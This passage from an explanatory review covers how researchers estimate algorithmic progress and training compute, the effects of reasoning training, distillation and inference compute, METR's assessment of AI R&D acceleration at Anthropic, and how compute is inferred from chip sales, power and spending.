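Nobody can observe the algorithmic factor directly, so researchers infer it from the improvement that compute doesn't explain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* first estimates k by comparing models that share a training recipe but differ in compute, so that better methods can't account for the differences in score. Only three families had enough data, all of them Meta's Llama models with four models in each, and k averaged 0.168. The paper then subtracts k × ln(compute) from the scores of record-setting models to get a, which rose by 0.297 a year. Achieving the same gain through compute alone would take e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6 times as much compute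 each year, which is the paper's estimate of algorithmic progress.

The estimated rate of progress is very sensitive to the slope, k. Llama 2 alone gives a slope of 0.20 and progress of 4× a year, while Llama 3.1 gives 0.12 and 20×. With a lower slope, compute explains less of the improvement, and each unexplained point is equivalent to more compute. The paper describes the Llama 3.1 result as suspicious but reports no good reason to drop it. Its full range of estimates is 1× to 50× a year.

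This uncertainty makes the forecast date uncertain too. If compute stopped growing and *a* continued to rise by 0.3 a year, another gain the size of that from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would take three and a half years. The paper's range for progress at fixed compute is 0.1 to 0.5 a year, so the gain could take from two to ten years.

### Why estimates of algorithmic progress differ

Published estimates of algorithmic progress range from about 3 to 60 times a year. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated about 3 times a year for pretraining between 2012 and 2023. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) obtained a similar figure from time horizons in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. The highest estimates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI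 safety nonprofit.

| Estimate | Progress per year | Range | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3× | 1.5–64× | Pretraining, 2012–2023 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5× | 2–40× | Mostly pretraining, through time horizons |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6× | 1–50× | Models that set capability records |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 9× | 3–40× | Models with the best methods at their release |
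| Epoch AI | 10× | 2–50× | Ho's best guess for all training |
| MIRI | 16–60× | 2–200× | The cheapest models to reach each capability level, 2023–2025 |

Some of the ranges are confidence intervals from a fitted model, while the last two are personal judgements. MIRI's range surrounds a final guess of 20 times.

Part of the spread comes from measuring different things. MIRI's post measures catch-up, which is how quickly the compute needed to reach a capability level falls after some model has first reached it. Developers who are catching up know that the level is attainable and can use the leading model's outputs to train a smaller one, a technique called distillation. A forecaster of future records instead needs to know how much better the leading models would become if compute stayed the same, and that progress can be slow even when catch-up is very fast.

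*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that the training compute of the top-scoring models in its data rose nearly 5,000-fold, far more than its estimates of the gains from shared algorithmic progress and from individual companies' methods. Those gains explain much more of the improvement in small models that reach a given score with less compute.

Results also depend heavily on which models are included. MIRI's post draws a line through the most compute-efficient models at each capability level, and some lines rest on only a few points. Epoch AI notes that at one level the line implies progress of 30,000 times a year. In a more extreme example, OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and roughly a fifth of the compute. Extended over a year, that difference would imply progress of 5¹², or 244 million times, but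 it mostly reflects how the two companies differed in efficiency at the time.

Ho and colleagues' statistical approach avoids such outliers by assuming that every developer's methods are equally good at any given date. Ho now calls this assumption clearly false, and reports Parker Whitfill's criticism that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower. Developers can differ greatly. In one version of the analysis in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, models near the top of the efficiency ranking got 186 times as much out of each unit of compute as models near the bottom.

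Close agreement between estimates can also mislead. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives three figures for algorithmic progress, each 3 or 4 times a year. One is an estimate for training, one comes from the prices of running open models, and one is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They don't corroborate each other much, because a method that makes a model cheaper to run may not make it cheaper to train.

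### Gains that depend on scale

All of these estimates treat algorithmic progress as a single multiplier that applies equally to small and large training runs. On a graph of capability against the logarithm of compute, a better method then moves the whole line without changing its slope. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, tested this assumption by removing individual innovations from small models and measuring how much efficiency the models lost. Earlier work had estimated that pretraining efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. The innovations the paper tested accounted for less than a 10-fold gain at small scale, and it estimated that others in the literature added less than another 10-fold.

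Much of the missing gain appeared when the Transformer, the design behind current language models, was compared with the older LSTM at higher compute. According to Epoch AI, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. If that pattern continues, the total gain over the older methods would exceed 20,000-fold at 10²³ FLOP. Most of that gain would come from switching to the Transformer and adopting Chinchilla's balance of parameters and data.

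If this is right, some of what researchers measure as algorithmic progress comes from applying a few old ideas at a larger scale, and that part would stop if compute stopped growing. However, the evidence is indirect, because the experiments used between 10¹³ and 10¹⁸ FLOP and the result at 10²³ FLOP is extrapolated over five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI also points out that the study did not test improvements in data or post-training. The study's estimate at 10²³ FLOP is 2.23 times a year, well below Ho's guess of 10.

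### Separating compute from algorithms

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate that an e-fold increase in training compute adds about 6.5 points to the ECI. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and compute affect capability only through their product, so an e-fold increase in effective compute adds the same 6.5 points. This provides a check on the growth rates. Suppose the record ECI score rises by 15 points a year, slightly more than the 14 that Epoch AI reports since September 2024. Effective compute must then grow by:

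e^(15/6.5) ≈ 10 times a year

Two plausible combinations would produce this. One is fivefold growth in training compute with twofold algorithmic progress. The other is 3.3-fold growth in compute, the rate Cunningham and colleagues cite for the world's stock of AI chips, with threefold algorithmic progress. But if training compute grows fivefold, Ho's guess of tenfold algorithmic progress would imply a rise of 25 points a year. That is far too fast, so either the guess or the 6.5 figure is too high.

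The trend in scores can't settle the matter. If g is the yearly growth of compute and h the yearly growth of the algorithmic factor, both in natural logarithms, then:

ECI points per year = k × (g + h)

A forecaster who knows the left-hand side and g still has two unknowns, k and h. More years of data don't help if compute and algorithms both grow steadily, because any value of k has a matching value of h that fits every year equally well. Each combination below produces 15 points a year with fivefold compute growth. The last column shows what each predicts if compute growth slows to twofold and algorithmic progress continues as before.

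| ECI points per e-fold (k) | Algorithmic progress per year | Points per year if compute growth slows |
|---|---|---|
| 9.3 | None | 6.5 |
| 6.5 | 2× | 9.0 |
| 4.5 | 5.6× | 10.9 |
| 3.5 | 14.5× | 11.8 |

To choose between these rows, researchers need models that differ in compute but use the same methods, as in the Llama families. Cunningham and colleagues instead take 6.5 from a regression across models in Epoch AI's data. Like any slope fitted across models from successive years, this one probably reflects some algorithmic progress, which would make the true k lower. The within-family slope of 0.168 on the Rosetta Stone scale also suggests a lower k. Combined with that paper's trend of 0.55 a year, it implies that effective compute grows about 26-fold a year, not tenfold. However, the within-family slope is based on only twelve models, none of them recent. Cunningham and colleagues add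 that public estimates of training compute since 2024 are scarce and uncertain, so g is not well known either.

The predictions in the last column also assume that algorithms improve at the same pace whatever happens to compute. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme counterexample based on the work on scale dependence. If T is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency, suppose that:

capability = min(A, T) × T

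Better algorithms help only until A reaches T. If developers then stop adding compute, capability remains at T² however good their algorithms become.

### If compute growth slows

Whitfill and colleagues model a different dependence, in which researchers need compute to discover better algorithms. They use METR's time horizon as the measure of capability and make three main assumptions:

- The time horizon depends on effective compute.
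- Algorithmic progress depends on the compute that researchers use for experiments, and becomes harder as algorithms improve.
- Training compute and experimental compute each remain a fixed share of a company's total research compute.

If γ is the percentage gain in the time horizon from 1% more effective compute, then:

horizon growth = γ × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)

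For algorithms, they borrow a standard model of how research produces ideas:

growth of algorithmic efficiency ∝ (experimental compute)^λ ÷ (algorithmic efficiency)^φ

λ measures how much extra experiments help, and φ how quickly ideas get harder to find. If experimental compute grows at a constant rate, algorithmic efficiency settles at a growth rate of λ/φ times that of experimental compute. If it grew faster than this, the denominator would outpace the numerator and slow it down, and if it grew more slowly, the reverse would happen. Since both kinds of compute grow in line with total research compute, the two equations combine into:

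horizon growth = γ × (1 + λ/φ) × growth of research compute

Time horizons and research compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, so γ must have been roughly constant too. If it stays constant, the growth rate of time horizons is proportional to that of compute, and a forecaster doesn't need to know how much past progress came from algorithms. Halving the growth rate of compute would then halve that of time horizons, so a doubling time of seven months would become fourteen.

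The paper applies this rule to OpenAI's forecast of its compute spending up to 2030, in which compute grows at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and then slows. With the slowdown, models would reach a time horizon of one month at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 under the old trend. At 80% reliability the delay is seven years, because models reach a given horizon later than at 50%, so more of the progress towards it happens after compute growth slows.

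To test whether γ is constant, the authors compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. A single slope explained 91% of the within-family variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, and 95% after a correction for how efficiently each model divided its compute between parameters and data. They inferred most of these horizons from benchmark scores and measured the Llama ones less carefully than METR usually does. The trend also flattened somewhat among the largest models, and they don't regard the test as decisive. Because methods don't change within a family, the comparison doesn't test their more contestable assumption that experimental compute drives algorithmic progress.

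Adding human researchers to the model weakens the result. Suppose λ/φ is 1, compute and labour contribute equally to algorithmic progress, and both have been growing at the same rate. If compute growth then halves while labour growth continues, horizon growth falls by 37.5% instead of 50%. The paper argues that companies would probably slow their hiring and compute spending together, which would restore the original result.

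By making compute the bottleneck, the model also rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI research fast enough to accelerate progress without more compute. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that for this to happen, each additional ECI point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic engineers reported a fourfold productivity gain from using Claude, which Cunningham and colleagues consider an overestimate. Claude models gained 16 ECI points in the same period, so the reported gain comes to 9% per point, which is below the threshold. However, the researchers think that the effect of each point is growing.

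In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) finds a self-sustaining acceleration in 49% of simulations but warns against reading this as a probability. Uncertainty about how quickly AI systems become cheaper to run accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in the outcome, more than all his other inputs together. To estimate how quickly capability would grow without more compute, he uses Whitfill and colleagues' figure that algorithms account for 46% of growth in time horizons. But in their model, algorithmic progress fades once experimental compute stops growing, so a figure from years when compute was expanding may not apply when it is fixed.

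## Does training compute still track capability?

Forecasters fitted most of their slopes to models whose developers used nearly all their training compute for pretraining. When EU lawmakers drafted the AI Act, pretraining made up 90% to 99% of the total, according to an article that Epoch AI wrote with contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter. Developers now use much more of their compute in other ways. Published figures for training compute usually count each operation in pretraining and post-training equally and leave out everything else. Epoch AI's own estimates do the same, so forecasts built on them have the same omissions. These figures could therefore have become a worse guide to capability even if compute still drives capability as strongly as ever.

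### Reasoning training

Reasoning training is a form of post-training that teaches a model to work through a problem before answering. Developers apply reinforcement learning to problems whose answers can be checked, such as maths questions. Over many rounds, the model gets better at long chains of reasoning, which lets it make good use of more computation on each question.

Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, a reasoning model that it believes OpenAI built on GPT-4o. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1-high scored 77%. On the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition questions, they scored 50% and 95%. Epoch AI thinks the reasoning training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. An extra 10% is 0.04 powers of ten, so a forecaster using the slope for models without reasoning, 9 ECI points per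 tenfold increase in compute, would have expected a gain of about 0.4 points.

Comparing o1-high with GPT-4o overstates what the training did by itself, because o1-high also reasons at length before each answer. Epoch AI is guessing about the compute and isn't certain that o1 was trained from GPT-4o. The starting point is clear for R1-Zero, an experimental model from DeepSeek, because its scores come from a single model at different stages of training. It scored 10% on AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest, before reinforcement learning and 71% after 8,000 steps, which used about a fifth as much compute as pretraining.

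Once researchers knew how to train reasoning models, post-training became more efficient, with each operation yielding far more capability than before. Developers then moved more compute into reasoning training, which changed the composition of total training compute. Like China's electricity use, total training compute now combines activities with different yields, so how much capability a given total indicates depends on the mix.

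Some of this effect should be temporary. Epoch AI reports that compute for reasoning training grew about tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute grew four- to fivefold a year. Developers could afford that pace only while reasoning training was a small part of the total. If pretraining stays fixed, each tenfold increase in post-training has a larger effect on total training compute than the last:

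| Post-training compute, relative to pretraining | Increase in total training compute |
|---|---|
| From 1% to 10% | 9% |
| From 10% to 100% | 82% |
| From 100% to 1,000% | 450% |

If post-training compute started at 1% of pretraining compute and grew tenfold every four months, it would catch up in about ten months, even if pretraining compute grew 4.5-fold a year. After that, further increases would be expensive and would noticeably raise total training compute. The post *METR Time Horizons* predicts that progress in time horizons will slow in 2026 or 2027 for this reason, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute spending.

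### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI used about 100 times as much training compute for each whole-numbered generation of GPT as for the one before, until GPT-5, released in August 2025. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although it did better on many useful tasks, including coding and search.

Epoch AI illustrates the saving with a hypothetical example in which OpenAI spent $200 million on pretraining GPT-4.5 and $2 million on post-training it. With the new reasoning methods, $2 million of post-training could bring a model with only $20 million of pretraining to the same performance. The total would fall from $202 million to $22 million, a factor of about 9.2. A forecaster who used total compute and assumed 9 ECI points per tenfold increase would have expected the cheaper model to score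 nearly 9 points lower. Epoch AI describes the tenfold saving in pretraining as a rough estimate from limited data, and the saving varies between benchmarks.

This explains how OpenAI could beat GPT-4.5 with less compute, but not why it didn't apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI ran out of time. In reinforcement learning, a model has to attempt tasks many times, and a larger model takes more time and compute to run. Developers also need many trial runs and a large supply of suitable tasks. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were consistently beating OpenAI's at coding, and many people had expected GPT-5 as early as November 2023. In Epoch's account, OpenAI scaled post-training as far as it could on a smaller model and released the result. Epoch inferred this from outside the company, and OpenAI may also have wanted a model that was cheap to run.

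The best models after GPT-4 were often not the largest, and GPT-5 was an extreme case. Epoch AI notes that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. Over the same period, the compute used in the largest training runs grew fivefold a year, or 56-fold in total. Llama 4 Behemoth, for example, used more than three times GPT-4's compute but did not clearly outperform other companies' best models.

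Epoch AI predicted that OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-6, would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI was adding many chips and post-training could not keep growing at its old rate for much more than a year without dominating the budget. The prediction could still be wrong if good pretraining data or tasks for reinforcement learning were in short supply. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, but testing the prediction requires a good estimate of Astra's training compute, and Cunningham and colleagues found public estimates for models since 2024 scarce and uncertain. Astra's high scores don't establish that it used more compute than GPT-4.5, because GPT-5 had already outperformed a model with more training compute.

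### Compute that the total leaves out

In distillation, a developer trains a small student model to reproduce the scores that a larger teacher model assigns to every possible next token in a text. The student learns how plausible each alternative was as well as which token came next, so it can learn more from the same amount of compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, Google's BERT, with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute.

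The usual training compute total for a distilled model omits some of the compute its capability depends on. DistilBERT could not have learned as it did without BERT, but its total includes neither BERT's training nor the computation needed to produce BERT's scores. Comparing only the two models' training runs could therefore give the false impression that compute hardly matters. Epoch AI reports that distillation is becoming standard among leading developers, and that Meta used Behemoth as the teacher for its smaller Llama 4 models.

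Adding the teacher's compute to the student's is difficult when one teacher has several students. If a developer trains five students from one teacher and adds the teacher's full compute to each, it counts the same operations five times. If it divides the teacher's compute by five, each student's total depends on how many other students the developer trained.

Compute counts also omit synthetic data, which is training text generated by another model. Microsoft's phi-4 was trained partly on text generated by GPT-4o, and producing that text took about 25% of phi-4's pretraining compute budget. Epoch AI calls this a relatively extreme case, yet leaving it out makes the count wrong by only about 0.1 powers of ten, which makes little difference to a forecast. Omitting GPT-4o's own training compute probably matters more, since phi-4 benefited from what GPT-4o had learned.

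The AI Act counts compute used to generate synthetic data, but President Biden's now-defunct executive order on AI did not. Neither approach easily covers newer practices. For example, the developers of the Chinese model Kimi K2 used models to generate entire practice environments for post-training, with tools, tasks and marking schemes.

Reward models are another omitted input. Reinforcement learning needs a way to judge the model's attempts, and developers often train a separate model to do this. They may generate millions of answers to train it. OpenAI researchers partly credited their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad to reward models and a "universal verifier". Epoch AI describes the computation involved as substantial but gives no figure, so it's hard to tell how much the omission matters.

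A forecast can still be sound if the compute total omits the same share for every model. If the usual total always missed a third of a model's compute, every model would be plotted too far left by the same distance, and the slope would be unaffected. The slope will change if the missing share does, as it will if developers adopt these methods faster than they expand their main training runs.

### Inference compute and tools

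A model can also perform better after training, with no additional training compute, if users let it reason for longer or give it tools such as a web browser or a place to run code. Epoch AI shows OpenAI's o3 scoring much higher with tools than without. Anthropic's Claude Code makes a Claude model far more capable at programming by connecting it to external tools and databases. On a graph of capability against training compute, a model's results with and without tools have the same compute value, so a trend line can't explain the difference between them.

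Inference compute is another omitted input, and it can distort the slope even when a forecaster compares many models. Suppose that capability depends on both kinds of compute:

capability = a + b × log(training compute) + d × log(inference compute per task)

Suppose also that whenever training compute rises tenfold, inference compute per task rises by a factor of 10^r. A forecaster who omits inference compute from the equation will find a slope of b + d × r. If b is 6, d is 3 and r is 0.5, the fitted slope is 7.5. If developers start to increase inference compute faster, so that r becomes 2, the fitted slope rises to 12, although training compute is no more productive than before. If inference compute then stops growing, the slope drops to 6. This may explain part of the steeper ECI trend among reasoning models, since they use much more compute per answer.

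Benchmark scores rose quickly in 2025 without much larger training runs. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl reported that between December 2024 and October 2025 the best score on GPQA Diamond rose from about 75% to 85%. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions by experts from over 100 fields, rose from about 5% to 25%. They attributed the gains largely to better techniques, above all reinforcement learning for reasoning.

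### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Outsiders usually have to guess at a company's compute, but METR examined Anthropic's internal figures for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

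*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post by the blogger thezvi, reproduces METR's summary of the information Anthropic gave METR. This included benchmark scores for unreleased models, efficiency measures for pretraining and reinforcement learning, training compute, headcount, and staff surveys. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information that it considered too sensitive.

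METR estimated that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), as measured by AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had given a figure of 1.7 times in the documentation for a recent model, Haiku 5.5, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer unreleased models.

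METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. If compute kept growing at the same rate, each tenfold increase in compute now comes with about 1.9 times as many AECI points as before. METR had thought beforehand that such a large acceleration would be surprising, because it would probably require a remarkable increase in some other input.

Algorithms would have to improve much faster to produce this acceleration on their own. The post *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that they account for 60% to 80% of AI progress. If their share was 70% before the acceleration and everything else continued at its old pace, algorithmic progress must have become 2.3 times as fast, since 0.3 + 0.7 × 2.3 ≈ 1.9. If their share was only 30%, as it would be if compute grew fivefold and algorithms improved twofold each year, algorithmic progress must have become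 four times as fast.

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. If that means 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, Anthropic would be advancing at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI's help. In the earlier list of failures, AI assistance is an omitted input that causes an efficiency change. Researchers with capable AI assistants find better methods sooner, and those methods produce more capability per operation.

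The evidence for the 80% is weaker than the evidence for an acceleration. In informal Slack polls, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. According to Infobae, METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because staff gave them little thought and because faster individuals don't necessarily make the whole company equally fast. Staff said that AI mostly helps human researchers and rarely contributes fully autonomously. METR also thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. The 80% applies to October 2026 and may be much too high for the months when the trend first steepened.

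METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models at around twice the old rate on well-specified tasks, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. AECI is skewed towards tasks with answers that are easy to check, so progress on messier work may have accelerated less. But METR may be underestimating the acceleration if growth has picked up again very recently or if AECI understates the effect on real work.

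Readers can't examine most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed it. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing the causes of the speedup would help competitors go faster too (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). The confident finding about training compute therefore depends heavily on trust in METR, whose own staff disagreed about parts of the evidence.

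### Other explanations for the acceleration

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano argue that spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. This is compatible with METR's finding on compute because that finding covers only the growth of training compute, and a company can also hire more researchers, run more experiments, or buy more data and practice tasks. METR had data on several of these inputs and still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, though it lists Anthropic's other sources of progress as a reason it may have overestimated AI's contribution. Outsiders cannot work out how much AI and the other inputs each contributed because of the redactions.

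The answer matters for Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" requires progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the cause to plausibly be AI rather than compute or other inputs. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold, but it hasn't if spending explains most of the speedup.

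A one-off increase in compute could also make progress look faster. Before METR's assessment, Todd suggested this in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored above trend on coding tasks. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which could mean that it was about five times as large. By the formula C ≈ 6 × N × D, a model with five times the parameters takes five times the compute to train on the same data, or 25 times if the data grow in proportion. If training compute grows fivefold a year, that would be one or two years' growth in a single step, which Anthropic could not repeat soon. However, price is a poor guide to size, because a company can also charge more for a better model.

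In *dprkay's Shortform*, the forum user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart with a jump in scores at Mythos, followed by a rise at 1.63 times the earlier rate. The points fit this line well. The jump would account for some of METR's figure of 1.9, but an acceleration would remain. With so few models, several lines will fit about equally well, and dprkay drew this one after leaving out the Sonnet models.

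The choice of baseline matters at least as much. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace look like an acceleration. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR says this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores understate how good its models were, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

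The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, gives a specific reason for the slow baseline. OpenAI's ECI scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, but Anthropic's scores did not speed up similarly until late 2025. Perhaps large-scale reasoning training took effect later at Anthropic, and AI assistance contributed little. This fits METR's view that other causes were important in late 2025. It is less persuasive for the following year, when METR, which had seen internal data on reinforcement learning, concluded that AI's contribution was growing. Even if the explanation is right, training compute is no better as a proxy, because reasoning training would have changed the slope, as it did at OpenAI.

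### Compute still matters

Developers who use these methods still need compute. Reasoning training works well only on a strong pretrained model, distillation requires a teacher model, and the AI agents that assist Anthropic's researchers also run on chips. Epoch AI expects the most advanced capabilities to keep appearing where developers spend the most on compute, and thinks training compute can still help regulators decide which models deserve scrutiny.

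Even GPT-5 looks less anomalous when all the compute used to develop it is counted. Epoch AI's comparison of GPT-5 with GPT-4.5 covers only each model's final training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development, which includes experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Developing GPT-5 therefore probably took more compute than developing GPT-4.5, although its final training run took less.

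To improve the proxy, a forecaster could weight each kind of compute by how much capability it yields, but researchers know little about these yields or how they affect one another. Reasoning training, for instance, may yield more when the pretrained model or the reward model is better. Counting all of a company's compute avoids the need for weights, but the total doesn't describe any particular model and requires data that companies rarely publish. Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI are in dollars and come from press reports of the company's projected spending, so converting them to operations requires further assumptions about what OpenAI paid for compute and how fully it used the chips.

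## Chip sales, power and spending as measures of compute

Leading developers rarely publish how much compute they used to train a model, so outsiders usually have to infer it from public records of what cloud companies spend, how many chips Nvidia sells and how much power a data centre draws. To estimate one model's training FLOP from these, a forecaster has to estimate how many chips the money bought, how many of them are running, which developer uses them and what share of that developer's chips trained the model. The forecaster multiplies these estimates together, so an error in any of them carries through to the final figure.

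### Estimating a single training run

If the hardware is known, the calculation is short. Epoch AI's *Estimation* page uses this formula:

training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds of training

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that chips achieve in practice. Large training runs typically reach 30% to 50%, because chips lose time waiting for memory and for one another.

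For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI put the cluster at 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips and the length of the run at 90 to 165 days. Take the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale (63,000 chips and 122 days), 40% utilisation, and the H100's peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second with 16-bit numbers:

63,000 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 × (122 × 86,400) ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The estimate ranges from 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations with all three inputs at their low ends to 7 × 10²⁶ with all three at their high ends. The inputs are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, and if their errors are independent, a range of about 1.4 to 4.8 × 10²⁶ is more reasonable. The result also depends on the number format. An H100 works twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise, and Epoch AI counts each operation the same in either format. A developer that switches to 8-bit training can therefore double its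 measured compute without adding chips.

When a developer publishes a model's size (N) and amount of training data (D), Epoch AI prefers to count operations with the formula 6 × N × D, because this avoids having to guess utilisation. Epoch labels each estimate by how far off it could be, with 90% confidence. The last column below converts that margin of error into ECI points, using the slope of 9 points per tenfold increase in compute for models without reasoning.

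| Label | Possible error either way | ECI points either way |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3× | 4 |
| Likely | 10× | 9 |
| Speculative | 31× | 13 |

Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is in the "speculative" group, so the uncertainty about its compute is worth nearly a year of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year. Random errors also make a fitted slope too shallow, because they spread models out along the compute axis without changing their scores:

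fitted slope = true slope × variance of true log compute ÷ (variance of true log compute + variance of the errors)

If true compute has a standard deviation of one power of ten across the models, errors of the "confident" size reduce the slope by 8% and those of the "likely" size by 27%.

### From spending to chips

Chip companies seldom say how many AI chips they sell. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) calculates unit sales for Nvidia and AMD by dividing revenue by an estimated price. AMD's MI325X sold for somewhere between $10,000 and $20,000, so $1 billion of revenue could mean 50,000 chips or 100,000. AMD also reports revenue from AI chips and ordinary processors together, so the AI chip revenue must be estimated too. Nvidia has disclosed more about its shipments, so the estimates of its sales are firmer. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* page, most of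 the ranges extend from the central estimate by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

Different buyers also get different amounts of compute for their money. An H100 costs over $20,000. Amazon pays only about $4,000 for its own Trainium2 chip, which has about two-thirds of the H100's peak speed. A billion dollars therefore buys fewer than 50,000 H100s, or enough Trainium2 chips to match about 165,000 H100s. The difference is partly due to Nvidia's profit, which is included in the H100's price. If cloud companies move towards chips of their own design, compute can grow faster than spending.

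Performance per dollar also improves unevenly. Epoch AI finds that it has risen by an average of 49% a year since 2023, but it was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation after the H100. A forecaster who applied the average rate to spending would have overestimated compute at first and underestimated its growth afterwards.

Total capital spending tracks AI compute even less closely. Bogaart and colleagues report that the largest cloud companies' capital spending has quadrupled since GPT-4's release in March 2023. But according to Epoch AI, quarterly additions of AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, or more than sixfold in two years. Better chips explain part of the difference. Capital spending also covers land, ordinary servers and, at Amazon, warehouses, so AI spending can grow faster than the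 total.

Chip counts avoid the problem of changing prices, but they miss differences in computing power between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 65% more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, while the combined computing power of the chips shipped doubled.

### From power to chips

OpenAI is the only leading developer to have disclosed its computing capacity over time in terms of electrical power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts these figures into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same combined peak speed in 8-bit operations.

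| End of year | Power (gigawatts) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | 103,000 | 515 |
| 2024 | 0.6 | 386,000 | 643 |
| 2025 | 1.9 | 1,743,000 | 917 |

Estimated compute grew 17-fold in two years while power grew 9.5-fold. Compute grew faster because newer chips do more computation per watt. Nvidia's GB200, a Blackwell chip, is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 and needs about 1.4 times the power. Rounding also affects the comparison, since a figure reported as "0.2" could be anything from 0.15 to 0.25.

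A power figure can also refer to either a whole data centre or only its AI chips. A data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its AI chips, because the rest of the servers, the networking and the cooling also need electricity. Dividing a data centre's total power by the rated power of one chip would therefore give about twice the actual number of chips.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) compares the power method with one based on OpenAI's reported spending on rented chips. The two nearly agree for the end of 2025, when the power method gives 1.74 million H100-equivalents and the spending method 1.64 million. For the end of 2024, they give 384,000 and 506,000. The power method therefore implies that OpenAI's compute grew 4.5-fold in 2025, and the spending method 3.2-fold. Extrapolating these growth rates would give very different forecasts, although the two methods'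 error ranges overlap.

The evidence on Anthropic conflicts more clearly. In a memo to investors, OpenAI put Anthropic's data centre capacity at about three-quarters of its own at the end of 2025, but Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year or rented cheaper chips. OpenAI's memo may also be biased, because it describes a competitor.

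### Peak speed and agentic inference

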